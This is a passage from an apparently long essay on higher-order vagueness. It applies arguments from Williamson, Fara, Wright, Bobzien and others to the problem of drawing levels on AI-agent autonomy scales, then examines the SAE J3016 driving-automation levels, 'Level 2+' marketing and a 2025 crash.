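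We can allow for this in the model by ruling out cut-offs above, say, 80. Versions 80 to 100 are then autonomous on every cut-off that any chain of small changes can reach, so they remain clear cases however many Ds we add. The designer now has a level with 21 members. But version 79 still fails at the sixth D, so the model contains an exact line between the versions that are clear at every order and the rest. The way people ordinarily use "autonomous" seems no more likely to fix a line there than at version 50.

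Designers can do better if they don't try to include every definitely autonomous version in the top level. In the original model, a standards body could set the lower limit of that level at version 80. Every version in the level would pass with six Ds to spare, and nobody would need to know where the cut-off is. However, the level would leave out versions 55 to 79, which are definitely autonomous too. With a wide margin, the standards body avoids calling a borderline case clear, but it has no special reason to choose 80.

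A middle level for definite borderline cases would be empty. A version is definitely borderline only if every version within five places of it is also borderline. That requires 11 consecutive borderline versions, and there are only 10. Bobzien likewise says that a sorites series has no clear borderline cases on Williamson's theory. Cobreros finds this natural, because disagreement about whether a word applies is often better evidence of a borderline case than agreement that the case is borderline. A committee that reserves its middle level for agents that everyone recognises as borderline could therefore find very few.

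### Can the vagueness run out?

Williamson sets out an argument that if the edges do not become exact almost at once, no further rounds of refinement by a committee will make them exact. He calls a sentence A first-order precise if it is true on every interpretation in the model or false on every one. A is second-order precise if the same also holds of DA, D¬A and any sentence built from them with words such as "and" and "not". Later orders allow further layers of D.

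The argument depends on the assumption that the relation between interpretations is symmetric, meaning that if one could easily have been correct from the standpoint of another, the reverse is also true. DA is then equivalent to D¬D¬DA. In the approval series, DA holds from version 55 and D¬DA holds up to version 49, so ¬D¬DA holds from version 50 and D¬D¬DA holds from version 55. Because the two sentences are equivalent, D¬D¬DA cannot be precise if DA is vague. Every sentence is first-order precise, second-order precise or vague at every order. "Child*" is second-order precise but not first-order precise, because it has borderline cases and their range has exact ends.

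*How vagueness could cut out at any order* points out that Williamson presents this argument without endorsing it. The argument's weak point is its assumption of symmetry, that if one interpretation is within range of another, the reverse is also true. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* argues that "definitely" is vague too, because it is unclear how similar an interpretation must be to count as one that could easily have been correct. Different interpretations may therefore have different margins. Suppose the margin is 6 at a cut-off of 50 but only 4 at a cut-off of 55. Then 55 is within range of 50, but 50 is out of range of 55.

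Without symmetry, vagueness could in principle stop at the third order or the tenth. But *Vagueness at every order* describes realistic models that drop the symmetry-based principle and shows that their logic supports vagueness at every order. The committee therefore has no guarantee that vagueness stops at some order or that it continues through all of them.

The exact margin of 5 was also a simplification. If the margin were 6, version 100 would pass with eight Ds but not nine. If the margin were 4, version 100 would pass with twelve but not thirteen. So it is also unclear how many Ds version 100 can pass with.

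### Fara's argument from gap principles

There is a more serious worry that higher-order vagueness leads to a contradiction. Delia Graff Fara, who earlier published as Delia Graff, directed this argument at theories on which borderline sentences are neither true nor false, supervaluationism among them. Defenders of such theories explain why we cannot find a boundary by saying that there is always a gap between the clear cases on either side. In the approval series, no definitely autonomous version comes directly after one that is definitely not autonomous. With A(n) for "version n is autonomous", the gap principle is:

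DA(n) → ¬D¬A(n − 1)

On its own, this is harmless. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, noted that it produces no paradox, but that taking higher-order vagueness seriously might merely postpone the difficulty. If the edge of "definitely autonomous" is blurred too, there should be a gap principle for DA, then for DDA, and so on. Writing Dᵏ for k Ds in a row, the general form is:

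DDᵏA(n) → ¬D¬DᵏA(n − 1)

Fara combined these principles with a strong rule for D that lets us infer DA from A. The rule is natural for anyone who reads D as "it is true that", because it seems impossible for a sentence to be true while the sentence saying that it is true is not.

The rule only lets us conclude that something is definitely true once we accept it as true. It differs from the conditional A → DA, which says that every autonomous version is definitely autonomous. Together with the matching conditional for ¬A, which makes every other version definitely not autonomous, that conditional would abolish borderline cases. Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, stress that supervaluationists can accept the inference and reject the conditional.

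The contradiction takes only two kinds of step:

1. Version 0 is not autonomous: ¬A(0).
2. By the rule for D, this is definite: D¬A(0).
3. By the first gap principle, version 1 is not definitely autonomous: ¬DA(1).
4. By the rule for D, this is definite: D¬DA(1).
5. By the gap principle for DA, version 2 is not definitely definitely autonomous: ¬DDA(2).

Each round moves one version up the series and adds a D. After k rounds we have ¬DᵏA(k), and after 100 rounds ¬D¹⁰⁰A(100). But version 100 is autonomous, so applying the rule for D a hundred times to A(100) gives D¹⁰⁰A(100), which contradicts that result. A finer series only delays the contradiction, which takes 1,000 rounds with 1,001 versions.

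Fara explained the problem with a picture that also fits the approval series. A person holds version 100 in the left hand and version 0 in the right. To show that there is no sharp boundary between autonomous and not autonomous, the person moves the right hand to a borderline version. To show the same for "definitely autonomous", the person moves it again, closer to the left hand. The gap principles require 100 such moves, but there are only 99 versions between version 0 and version 100.

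A committee might put a buffer level between "autonomous" and "not autonomous", then more buffers at the edges of that one, and so on, but it would run out of versions in the same way before it had buffered every edge. Two neighbouring versions would then have to fall on opposite sides of an edge with nothing between them.

Epistemicists avoid the contradiction by rejecting the rule for D, because something can be true without being knowable. In the margin model, for example, version 52 is autonomous but not definitely autonomous. All the gap principles hold in this model, and ¬D¹⁰⁰A(100) is true. Epistemicists must therefore accept the result that troubled the designer, that even version 100 is not a clear case at every order.

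### Weakening the rule or giving up the gaps

Cobreros proposes that supervaluationists weaken the rule too. The rule holds if validity means preserving truth on every way of making the language precise, regardless of standpoint. But that makes truth exact and rules out even second-order vagueness. Cobreros instead defines truth relative to a standpoint. A sentence is true from a standpoint if it is true on every alternative admissible from it. "Version 57 is autonomous" is true from the standpoint of 50, because the admissible cut-offs run from 45 to 55. "Version 57 is definitely autonomous" is not true from 50, because it fails at 55. So inferring DA from A can lead from a truth to something that is not true.

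On this view, asserting "A, but not definitely A" is still contradictory. But you don't need a different version each time, because one version can be a borderline case both of "autonomous" and of "definitely autonomous", as versions 50 to 54 are in the model. Cobreros constructs a four-item series whose two ends are clear at every order and in which all the gap principles needed for Fara's derivation are true together. This shows that the principles can be consistent with completely clear cases, which the fixed-margin model could not show.

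However, weakening the rule may not be enough. Incurvati and Schlöder report that Elia Zardini has derived a higher-order paradox without the rule. They also consider the step from A to DA central to what "definitely" means, so they keep it and give up the gap principles.

Supervaluationists cannot call a gap principle false. In classical logic, that would imply that some definitely autonomous version comes directly before one that is definitely not autonomous, which leaves no room for borderline cases between them. They can instead refuse to assert the general gap principle without asserting its negation. They can also refuse to assert of any two neighbours that one is definitely autonomous and the other definitely not. These refusals fit the sense that there is no sharp boundary, but are too weak to start the step-by-step argument through the series.

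To block Zardini's argument, Incurvati and Schlöder also weaken the logic of D. They give up the principle that if a conditional and its first part are both definite, then so is its second part (D(A → B) → (DA → DB)). One can still infer "definitely B" after asserting both "definitely A" and "definitely, if A then B", but one loses the general conditional and, with it, some familiar ways of reasoning from assumptions. This is a considerable loss, because Incurvati and Schlöder present how much of classical logic their theory keeps as one of its strengths.

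Neither reply gives a committee an exact edge to adopt, so a line between permitted and forbidden versions still needs a practical justification.

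## Could higher-order vagueness be an illusion?

The relocation argument is strongest if every attempt to separate the unclear cases from the clear ones leaves further unclear cases at the new boundary. Several philosophers deny that borderline cases recur in this way. If they are right, adding a level for borderline cases might at least not require an endless series of further levels.

### Wright and the buffer zones

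Crispin Wright thinks that higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and he attributes the illusion to what he calls the Buffering view. On this view, the borderline cases of "red" form a zone between the things that are red and the things that are not. This zone cannot have sharp edges, so further zones must separate it from its neighbours, and so on without end. Wright traces the view to two intuitions.

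Dummett thought that a new word such as "eminence" would not make the line between hills and mountains precise. Bertrand Russell thought much the same about banning the use of a word in doubtful cases, since it would be doubtful where the ban applied.

The other intuition comes from how smoothly some series change. Suppose we define "pearl" so that an object with a certain chemical make-up is a pearl if it formed naturally in an oyster, and no object without that make-up is a pearl. This leaves artificial pearls undecided. In a row that runs from natural through artificial to plastic pearls, the undecided cases begin and end at exact places. A row of colour patches from red to orange shows no such breaks. One possible explanation is that the colours, unlike the pearls, have borderline borderline cases.

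Wright replies that no number of zones explains the smoothness. Suppose someone has described every version in the approval series, and the closest two with incompatible descriptions are version 44, "not autonomous", and version 55, "autonomous". Version 45's description, such as "borderline", must then be compatible with both. If version 45 is also not autonomous, its description leaves out something important. If it isn't, the series changes abruptly right after version 44. So a complete description of a finite series can't be smooth.

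An incomplete description can be smooth without using any vague words. Wright's example is a boy who grows from 5 feet to 6 feet. We can say he is exactly 5 feet tall, then 5 feet give or take an inch, then exactly 5 feet 1 inch, and so on. Each description is precise and compatible with the next. The example removes one reason to believe in borderline borderline cases, but it doesn't rule them out.

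Wright (1992) also argues that endless buffers lead to contradiction. His argument resembles Fara's and relies on a similar rule for inferring "definitely A" from A. *A Note on the Logic of (Higher-Order) Vagueness* (1993) replies that the rule is valid, but that Wright uses it inside a subordinate deduction, where we suppose something only for the sake of argument, and the rule does not work there.

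His later version avoids the disputed rule. Let a sentence be absolutely true if it stays true with any number of Ds in front of it. On plausible assumptions, whatever is absolutely true is also absolutely absolutely true. Now suppose it is an absolute truth that there is a buffer at the edge of "absolutely autonomous" too:

1. It is absolutely true that version 0 is not absolutely autonomous.
2. If version 1 were absolutely autonomous, it would be absolutely absolutely autonomous, with no buffer between it and version 0.
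3. So version 1 is not absolutely autonomous, and this is absolutely true because everything we derived it from is.

After 100 rounds, version 100 is not absolutely autonomous either. One can accept this result, as in Williamson's fixed-margin model, where even the claim that version 100 is autonomous becomes false once enough Ds are put in front of it. Anyone who thinks that some cases are clear at every order has to reject at least one buffer.

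Wright's diagnosis of Dummett's intuition matters more for autonomy scales. He suggests that we expect "eminence" to fail because we sense that we could not follow the instruction to use it. We can learn to recognise purple as a colour between red and blue, but there is no such colour between red and orange, so someone who hesitates over a patch there has not recognised a third colour. They have failed to reach either verdict, which Wright describes as a "drying of the springs of opinion". When we call the patch borderline, we are then saying something about people, for instance that their views of it are weak and unstable. Since "borderline" describes us and "red" describes the patches, Wright infers that the boundary between red and borderline red cannot be vague.

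Stewart Shapiro reaches a similar conclusion by asking where the vagueness of "borderline bald" could come from. On his account, a man is borderline bald if competent speakers could disagree about him. The number of hairs on his head is exact, so Shapiro attributes the remaining vagueness to the phrase "competent speaker". Bobzien, in *In defense of true higher-order vagueness*, answers that a description can mention people or particular objects and still mark out a place on a scale. Everything that fits the description "yellower than this cheese but less yellow than that tulip" has a place on the spectrum, even though the description doesn't name a colour. Likewise, even if "borderline autonomous" only records hesitation, we can still ask at which version in the approval series people start to hesitate, and the answer seems no clearer than where autonomy begins.

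If Wright is correct, "put the unclear cases here" is a poor instruction for an intermediate level, because assessors have no concept of an unclear case to guide them. A level with its own positive description, like purple between red and blue, would work better. A committee could also reserve the level for agents over which at least three of ten trained assessors hesitate. The committee would then be counting people instead of judging the agent, but an agent could change level just because the assessors had changed.

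### Raffman on optional verdicts

Diana Raffman's doubts begin with the observation that speakers call things borderline but do not ordinarily call them borderline borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "know", because the result is confusing, though still meaningful. Some specialists do repeat the word. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, mentions medical descriptions of "borderline-borderline" patients, from the classification of leprosy. She treats these as examples of sorting into finer categories, which she distinguishes from higher-order vagueness.

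Raffman also holds that nobody ever has to call a case borderline. Her empirical evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, without calling any shade borderline. This supports her view somewhat, but it doesn't show that these speakers would all draw the line at the same shade, or that any of them would draw it in the same place a week later.

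Defenders of mandatory borderline cases point to the ending "-ish". A pupil who thinks that "noonish" means "within ten minutes of noon" has not learned the word, because learning it includes recognising that some times are borderline.

Raffman distinguishes mandatory from permissible verdicts. On a view like hers, version 0 must count as supervised, but a competent speaker may call version 47 "supervised" or "autonomous", or decline to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem with treating such verdicts as mere permissible variations. Learning that "judgement" is also correct doesn't make a writer less confident in the spelling "judgment", but someone who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" can no longer claim to know that it is seaworthy. Similarly, an assessor may be permitted to call version 47 supervised, but should not then offer that label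 as evidence that the agent is safe.

According to Bobzien, one of Raffman's arguments against higher orders is that because no case can be definitely borderline, none can be borderline borderline. But on the standard definition, if no case is definitely borderline, every borderline case is borderline borderline. Suppose that A is borderline (BA) but not definitely borderline (¬DBA). Whatever is definitely the case is the case, so D¬BA would make BA false. Since BA is true, ¬D¬BA follows. Together, ¬DBA and ¬D¬BA are the definition of BBA.

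Raffman can resist this derivation because she defines borderline cases using pairs of incompatible words, such as "red" and "orange". Bobzien objects that her argument then no longer treats "borderline borderline" as the result of applying the same word twice.

If Raffman is right that verdicts on borderline cases are optional, two competent assessors can place version 47 on different levels without either making a mistake. Adding an intermediate level gives them a third permissible answer, but they don't have to use it. Better training might not make them agree, since neither has misunderstood the words. An organisation that needs one answer must therefore choose it on other grounds.

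### Is "vague" itself vague?

Some philosophers have tried to prove that borderline borderline cases exist by arguing that the word "vague" is itself vague. Roy Sorensen's argument uses a series of invented words, which can be adapted to the approval series. A version is "k-supervised" if it is either supervised or numbered below k. "0-supervised" means the same as "supervised", so it is vague. "80-supervised" is precise, because it applies to versions 0 to 79 by their numbers and to none of the later ones, which are clearly not supervised. Somewhere in between, the words stop being vague, but there seems to be no exact k at which this happens. So "vague" seems to have borderline cases too.

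Dominic Hyde used this result to argue that the usual account of vagueness in terms of borderline cases already covers the higher orders. Michael Tye objected that the result shows only that some borderline borderline cases exist, not that every vague word has them.

Achille Varzi, in *Higher-Order Vagueness and the Vagueness of 'Vague'*, thinks that even Tye concedes too much. Sorensen's proof presupposes borderline borderline cases, so it can't establish that there are any. Suppose that, in the adapted series, exactly versions 45 to 54 are borderline cases of "supervised". Then "54-supervised" is vague, because version 54 is still borderline, but "55-supervised" is precise, so the words become precise at an exact point. That point is unclear only if it is already unclear which version is the last borderline case.

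Wright regards the vagueness of "vague" as a separate issue. "Vague" could sort all words into two exact groups even if some vague words had endless orders of borderline cases. It could also be unclear whether some words are vague even if no word had borderline borderline cases. A committee that wants to know whether the edges of its new level are unclear therefore learns little from this dispute and has to look at the level's description instead.

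### Could the orders come to an end?

J. A. Burgess argued in 1990 for the less sweeping position that higher-order vagueness exists but ends at a fairly low order. If it ends at the second order, it may be unclear whether version 44 is borderline, but doubts of this kind begin at an exact point. A committee could in principle put the edge of its intermediate level there.

It would first have to find the point, though, and that looks no easier than finding the last supervised version.

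According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about higher-order vagueness are hard to sustain without also rethinking ordinary borderline cases. In *Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bolton (2018) rejects the traditional definition of a vague expression as one that has borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries. Bolton argues that this definition would commit us to higher-order vagueness, finds several problems with that result, and concludes that the definition is wrong.

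### Two meanings of "borderline"

Susanne Bobzien thinks the sceptics have confused two ordinary uses of "borderline". Someone sorting colour patches into blue and green boxes might call a patch borderline because it belongs in neither, and fetch a third box for it. Someone else might call a patch borderline because they cannot tell whether it is blue.

The sorter can tell that the patch is neither blue nor green, whereas the other person can tell neither that it is blue nor that it is green. A patch that belongs in the third box is not blue and lies between the blue patches and the green ones. But a patch may be blue even if nobody can tell that it is, and there may be a sharp line between blue and green that nobody can find.

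The two uses also behave differently when we repeat them. The sorter may find patches between the green box and the middle box and fetch another box for them. If every gap gets a new box in each round, the 2 original boxes become 3, then 5, then 9, with 2ⁿ + 1 boxes after n rounds. Every box contains something, and no patch is in two boxes. The 101 versions in the approval series could fill 65 boxes after six rounds, but a seventh round would require 129, so the sorter would have to stop, which isn't paradoxical.

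Repeating "cannot tell" requires no new categories. If nobody can tell whether a patch is blue, it may also be true of the same patch that nobody can tell whether anyone can tell. Bobzien argues that the supposed paradoxes arise when philosophers add assumptions that come from sorting things into categories, such as that each order of vagueness has its own cases and that no case belongs to more than one order. Without those assumptions, she says, the arguments against higher-order vagueness fail.

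Bobzien finds this mixture in Wright's work. She says he moves too quickly from "neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain" to a third kind of thing, and assumes that some cases are definitely borderline. This is a little harsh, because Wright attributes the third kind to his opponents and rejects it himself. The two largely agree that the hierarchy of buffer zones is a mistake, but they disagree about whether any higher-order vagueness remains without it. Bobzien has shown that some could.

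The distinction is useful for scale designers because an autonomy level is a category to which assessors assign agents. A "partly supervised" level makes sense if assessors can recognise some agents as neither supervised nor autonomous. But if they cannot tell whether version 47 is supervised, moving it to the middle level wrongly treats their uncertainty as a finding that it is neither.

### Borderline at every order

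Bobzien's own theory builds on the "cannot tell" use. She reads BA as "one cannot tell whether A", where "one" means people who have no handicap in judging the matter. The distinctive axiom of Bobzien's theory is that whatever is borderline is borderline borderline:

BA → BBA

Under a matching axiom, whatever is clear is clearly clear (DA → DDA, where D means "definitely"). Applying the two axioms repeatedly makes every borderline case borderline at every order and every clear case clear at every order.

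Suppose versions 45 to 54 are borderline. They are then borderline at every higher order too, and all the other versions stay clear however many Ds we add. Bobzien calls the theory columnar because a chart with one row for each order would show a single column of borderline cases. In Williamson's fixed-margin model, the borderline cases shift from order to order.

On Bobzien's theory, a sorites series has no clear borderline cases, and if it has any borderline cases, nobody can tell that it does. This blocks the contradictions, which all depend on assuming either that some cases are clearly borderline or that it is clear that borderline cases of some kind exist. In Wright's argument about absolute truth, for example, one would have to give up the supposition that the buffer is an absolute truth.

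The supervaluationist Rosanna Keefe asks why we cannot sometimes determine that we can't determine whether a word applies. If we can, there are clear borderline cases. In *Reply to Rosanna Keefe's 'Modelling higher-order vagueness'*, Bobzien (2015) repeats her earlier answer to this objection. If the speaker means only "I can't tell, but someone better qualified might", the claim is too weak to support the objection. Otherwise, the speaker must have noticed something that distinguishes the case from the clear cases on both sides, and has therefore started sorting cases into a third category. These do not seem to be the only options. An assessor with complete logs who says that nobody could determine whether the word applies to version 50 is not just admitting a personal limitation, and has not obviously put the version in a third category.

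Keefe also thinks that people distinguish borderline cases near one end of the zone from those near the other. In the approval series, version 46 seems closer to being clearly supervised than version 53 does, yet the columnar logic treats them alike. Bobzien replies that the logic is meant only to explain why there is an unclear stretch and why we cannot say where it starts or ends. She explains the difference between the two ends with another sense of "borderline", in which something is borderline clearly red if it is only just clearly red. That helps with the clear cases at the edges of the zone, but it doesn't explain the difference between versions 46 and 53, which are both inside it.

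There is also an exact line between the last clear case and the first borderline one, which looks like the kind of boundary vague words are supposed to lack. Bobzien accepts this because "borderline" is a technical term in her theory, and part of its meaning is that nobody can find the line. Keefe objects that a technical term leaves open what real borderline cases are like. Bobzien answers that a theory's job is to explain how people behave along a sorites series, where they hedge, disagree and change their minds. One can describe this behavior without the word "borderline".

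If Bobzien is right, a level reserved for borderline cases has no clear members. Assessors could not tell that version 50, or any other version, belonged there, so a training manual could not include any certain examples. Nor could they tell whether the level was empty. A level with stated limits, such as versions 30 to 70, does not have this problem because anyone can check a version's number.

### Ordinary vagueness is enough

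The relocation argument does not depend on higher-order vagueness. Wright describes a small child who knows the words "red" and "blue" but not "purple", and who sorts many reddish purple bricks into the red bin and many bluish purple ones into the blue bin. If someone teaches the child the word "purple" using a few royal purple bricks and provides a third bin for them, the child will probably prefer to put many of the other purple bricks there too. The new word has narrowed what the child means by "red" and "blue", and there are now ordinary borderline cases between red and purple and between purple and blue.

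The same can happen when a committee adds "partly supervised" to a two-level scale. Assessors who used to call version 35 supervised may now call it partly supervised, because the old label never fit well. But if the new description says only that people approve "a substantial share" of the agent's actions, some versions will be unclear cases of that. These are first-order borderline cases of the new description, and they exist whether or not "supervised" had any borderline borderline cases. Someone who rejects higher-order vagueness must therefore still expect disputes at both edges of the new level.

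If higher-order vagueness is an illusion, the argument no longer guarantees that every further level will fail in the same way. Wright asks how Dummett could know that "eminence" would not work. People might come to use "hill", "eminence" and "mountain" without hesitation or disagreement, so why not "try it out and see"? Hampton and colleagues came close to doing that with everyday categories, and the middle option did not make the students' answers more consistent. A committee that describes its new level well might get a better result, but it would have to test its own assessors to find out.

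## Can a scale be defined so that nothing falls between its levels?

The car industry has been trying to define such a scale for more than a decade. Engineers, regulators and advertisers sort driving features into six levels. The committee that maintains the levels has tried to define them so strictly that no feature can fall between two of them, but carmakers still advertise in-between levels.

The definitions appear in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016 and first published in 2014. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text. The April 2021 edition is still current. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

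### Six levels and five questions

The levels describe how a person and a system share the work of driving, which consists of steering, controlling the speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing where to go does not count. The levels also depend on who performs the fallback, which is what has to happen when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions its maker designed it for, such as slow motorway traffic. A person may drive on, but a system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", for example by parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

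| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | – |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one of the two | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person | Limited |
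| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car can offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. When all of these are off, the driver is at Level 0.

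We can turn the criteria into a chain of yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the feature steer or control the speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it do both at once?
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary?
5. Does it work in all conditions that a human driver could manage?

The level is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". Every feature gets exactly one level, because either there is a first "no" or all five answers are "yes". In this sense, it is easy to define a scale so that nothing falls between its levels.

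But a chain of questions can sort every case with nothing left over even if the questions are vague. "Is it supervised?" divides the whole approval series into "yes" and "no", yet version 47 is still a borderline case. To rule out borderline cases, the questions need exact answers.

### Why there is no Level 2.5

J3016 includes several rules meant to keep features from falling between levels. Under one of them, the maker assigns a feature's level based on how it intends the person and the system to divide the work, not on measurement. SAE International adds that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify a feature's level.

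The reason is easy to see for the fourth question, which concerns every situation that calls for a fallback. Suppose a feature performs 1,000 fallbacks in independent tests without a failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this shows only that its failure rate in such situations is below about 0.3 per cent (3 divided by 1,000, a standard approximation). More successful tests would lower that limit but never bring it to zero.

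A failure doesn't determine a feature's level either. If a Level 5 feature meets a road it cannot handle, it does not automatically drop to Level 4. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still has the role of being ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. So two cars could behave identically, each with an attentive person at the wheel, and one could be Level 2 and the other Level 4. The maker's intention makes the classification exact, but an observer at the roadside cannot tell what the maker intended.

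Another rule makes the levels nominal rather than ordinal, which means that the numbers are names, not ranks. Level 4 is not supposed to be "better" than Level 3. SAE International is not entirely consistent about this, since it also refers to the "lower two" and "upper three" levels in the same document. The levels do have an order, because each one gives the system more to do than the one before. The rule is more convincing as a warning that a higher number does not mean a better or more sophisticated product.

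The levels are also mutually exclusive, so a feature cannot be at both Level 3 and Level 4. It is also wrong to call a feature Level 2.5, Level 4.7 or a "partial" Level 4. SAE International rules out fractions because they would obscure who does what. This is a good reason, because the levels tell people what they have to do. A driver can be told to watch the road or told that there is no need to, but would struggle to follow an instruction halfway between the two.

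### The line between Level 3 and Level 4

According to SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), the main change in 2021 was to clarify the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 feature always performs the fallback itself when one is necessary, while a Level 3 feature relies on a person at least sometimes. A feature that can pull over by itself where there is a clear hard shoulder, but needs a person where there is none, is Level 3 however rarely it needs that person.

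In a hypothetical series of 101 traffic-jam features, numbered 0 to 100, feature n handles n per cent of all fallback situations without a person. Features 0 to 99 are Level 3, and only feature 100 is Level 4. The cut-off is exact, and anyone who knows the percentages can find it.

There is also a reason for the cut-off to be exactly there. Someone using feature 99 has to stay awake for the one situation in a hundred that the feature cannot handle, while someone using feature 100 can go to sleep. The tolerance principle is therefore false for the series of fallbacks. It seems so plausible for the approval series because no step in the middle of that series changes the person's job to a comparable degree.

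The drawback is that Level 3 contains 100 of the 101 features, from one that never brings the car to safety to one that almost always does. The proposal to call an agent autonomous after a single unapproved action had the same problem. A carmaker that has built feature 99 will want to distinguish it from feature 0, and the obvious way is to call it "Level 3.9".

"Whenever necessary" is also less exact than it looks when applied to real machines, because no system can park a car after a total loss of power. SAE International therefore accepts that a Level 4 car may stop where it is after a "rare, catastrophic" failure, and it leaves such events out of the definition. But it gives no figure for "rare". One total breakdown in a million trips is surely rare and one in ten is not, but there is no obvious rate at which breakdowns stop being rare.

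A similar difficulty arises when a person ignores a Level 3 feature's request to take over and the car stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. This does not count as a fallback by the system, because it happens after the system has disengaged. Yet stopping in place can also be the minimal risk condition of a Level 4 car. The two cars may make the same manoeuvre but differ in level because of what their makers designed the system to do before it gave up control.

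### Words that stay vague

Other boundaries depend on words that have borderline cases. The first question is whether a feature works on a "sustained" basis, which it does only if it responds to events outside the car and keeps working between them. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control keeps running, but it doesn't qualify either because it doesn't respond to anything outside the car.

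This definition is better than a minimum number of seconds because it refers to what the feature does, but it still leaves unclear cases. In a series of steering features, the first might nudge the car only when it is about to leave its lane, perhaps once in ten minutes. Each later feature corrects the steering slightly earlier and more often, until the last one steers all the time. The first is lane-keeping assistance, which J3016 excludes as momentary, and the last is lane centring, which is Level 1. The definition of "sustained" gives no number of corrections per minute at which one becomes the other.

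The line between Levels 2 and 3 has a similar weak point. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road, whereas a Level 3 user only has to respond to the system's requests. Each request must be "timely" and leave sufficient time for an appropriate response. Suppose one feature gives 10 seconds' warning, the next gives 9.9 seconds, and so on down to no warning at all. None of these 100 steps seems to turn a timely request into a late one, but a person who gets no warning has to watch the road constantly, like a Level 2 driver. The veto time in Sheridan and Verplank's scale can shrink in the same way until the veto is worthless.

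In *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, MacRae and Khan (2023) report that several analysts at the research firm S&P Global Mobility find the handover from car to driver the hardest part of the standard to apply. The standard does not state a safe interval between the warning and the takeover, or define a successful handover. One of the analysts, Jeremy Carlson, thinks research on human behaviour suggests that no reasonable interval exists. If he is right, a regulator who fixed a minimum of 10 seconds would make "timely" precise without making Level 3 safe, and a default rule for unclear cases would have the same limitation.

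At the top of the scale, a Level 5 feature has to drive wherever a "typically skilled" human could "reasonably" drive an ordinary car. White-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice are among the exceptions, but snow can get heavier gradually, and skilled drivers disagree about when to stay at home. Restrictions unrelated to technology are also excepted, so a feature that can handle every road in the United States may count as Level 5 even if legal or business reasons keep it from crossing the border.

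The rule that one unmanageable road does not automatically demote a Level 5 feature resembles the tolerance principle. If we applied it to one road after another, a feature that could not drive anywhere would still be Level 5. Reading the level from the maker's intention stops this argument, because the maker either designed the feature for all roads or did not. But a level assigned this way does not depend on which roads the feature can actually handle. Whether the feature can really drive everywhere is a separate question, and it has borderline cases.

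### Level 2+ and Level 2.999

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there was no Level 2-Plus, 3-Plus or 4-Plus. "There are no in-betweens!" she said. She also called the six-level standard a convention that could have been different, and said that without it people would not even have the vocabulary to argue about it.

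The industry used "Level 2+" anyway. By 2023, according to MacRae and Khan, many carmakers were avoiding Level 3 and treating Level 2+ as an end goal. S&P Global Mobility forecast that Level 2+ would have 15 times Level 3's share of production by the end of the decade.

The label "Level 2+" was ambiguous rather than vague, because it meant different things in different places. In most of the world, it meant that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while they watched the road. Chinese law did not allow this at Level 2, so in China the label referred to navigation-guided driving, in which the car followed a planned route, changing lanes and overtaking on its own, while the driver's hands stayed on the wheel. A hands-on car with route guidance was therefore Level 2+ in China and might be plain Level 2 elsewhere.

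Each of the two meanings also gives the label good examples of its own, which Sainsbury's picture of classification requires of a useful category. Drivers can learn something from "hands off, eyes on" that "Level 2" leaves out. However, both meanings describe cars that drivers have to supervise, and all such cars are Level 2, so neither meaning describes a case between Levels 2 and 3. The carmakers wanted a new label because Level 2 contains very different products, although nobody found these products hard to place.

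Liability gave carmakers another reason to build cars at Level 2+. Carlson reported that many had Level 3 systems that could work at up to 130 km/h, but that some would not sell them until national regulators had settled who was liable for a crash. They could perhaps upgrade the Level 2+ cars later through software. A sharper definition of Level 3 would not have removed this reason.

Li (2025), in *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars*, reports that Chinese carmakers commonly advertised their cars' functions as Level 2.9 or 2.999, and calls these numbers meaningless. Yu Chengdong of Huawei, whose technology several Chinese carmakers use, had earlier promised customers an "L2.9999 experience".

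Adding another nine to a level such as 2.999 brings the number closer to 3 but does not change the driver's duties. With k nines after the decimal point, the number is 3 − 10⁻ᵏ, which is below 3 for every k. J3016 also defines no distance between Levels 2 and 3, so a car cannot have covered 99.9 per cent of it. We could define a Level 2.999 car as one that handles 999 out of 1,000 situations correctly, but its driver would still have to watch all 1,000, because nobody knows in advance which one will go wrong. The fraction might describe the car accurately and still mislead people about their duties.

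One night in March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with its driving assistance switched on. The system detected an obstacle and prompted the driver to take over. According to Xiaomi's data, the driver did so immediately, but the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and all three people in it died. Li quotes a teacher who had once admired the car and asked how anyone could solve such a problem in three seconds. At 116 km/h, a car travels nearly 100 metres in that time.

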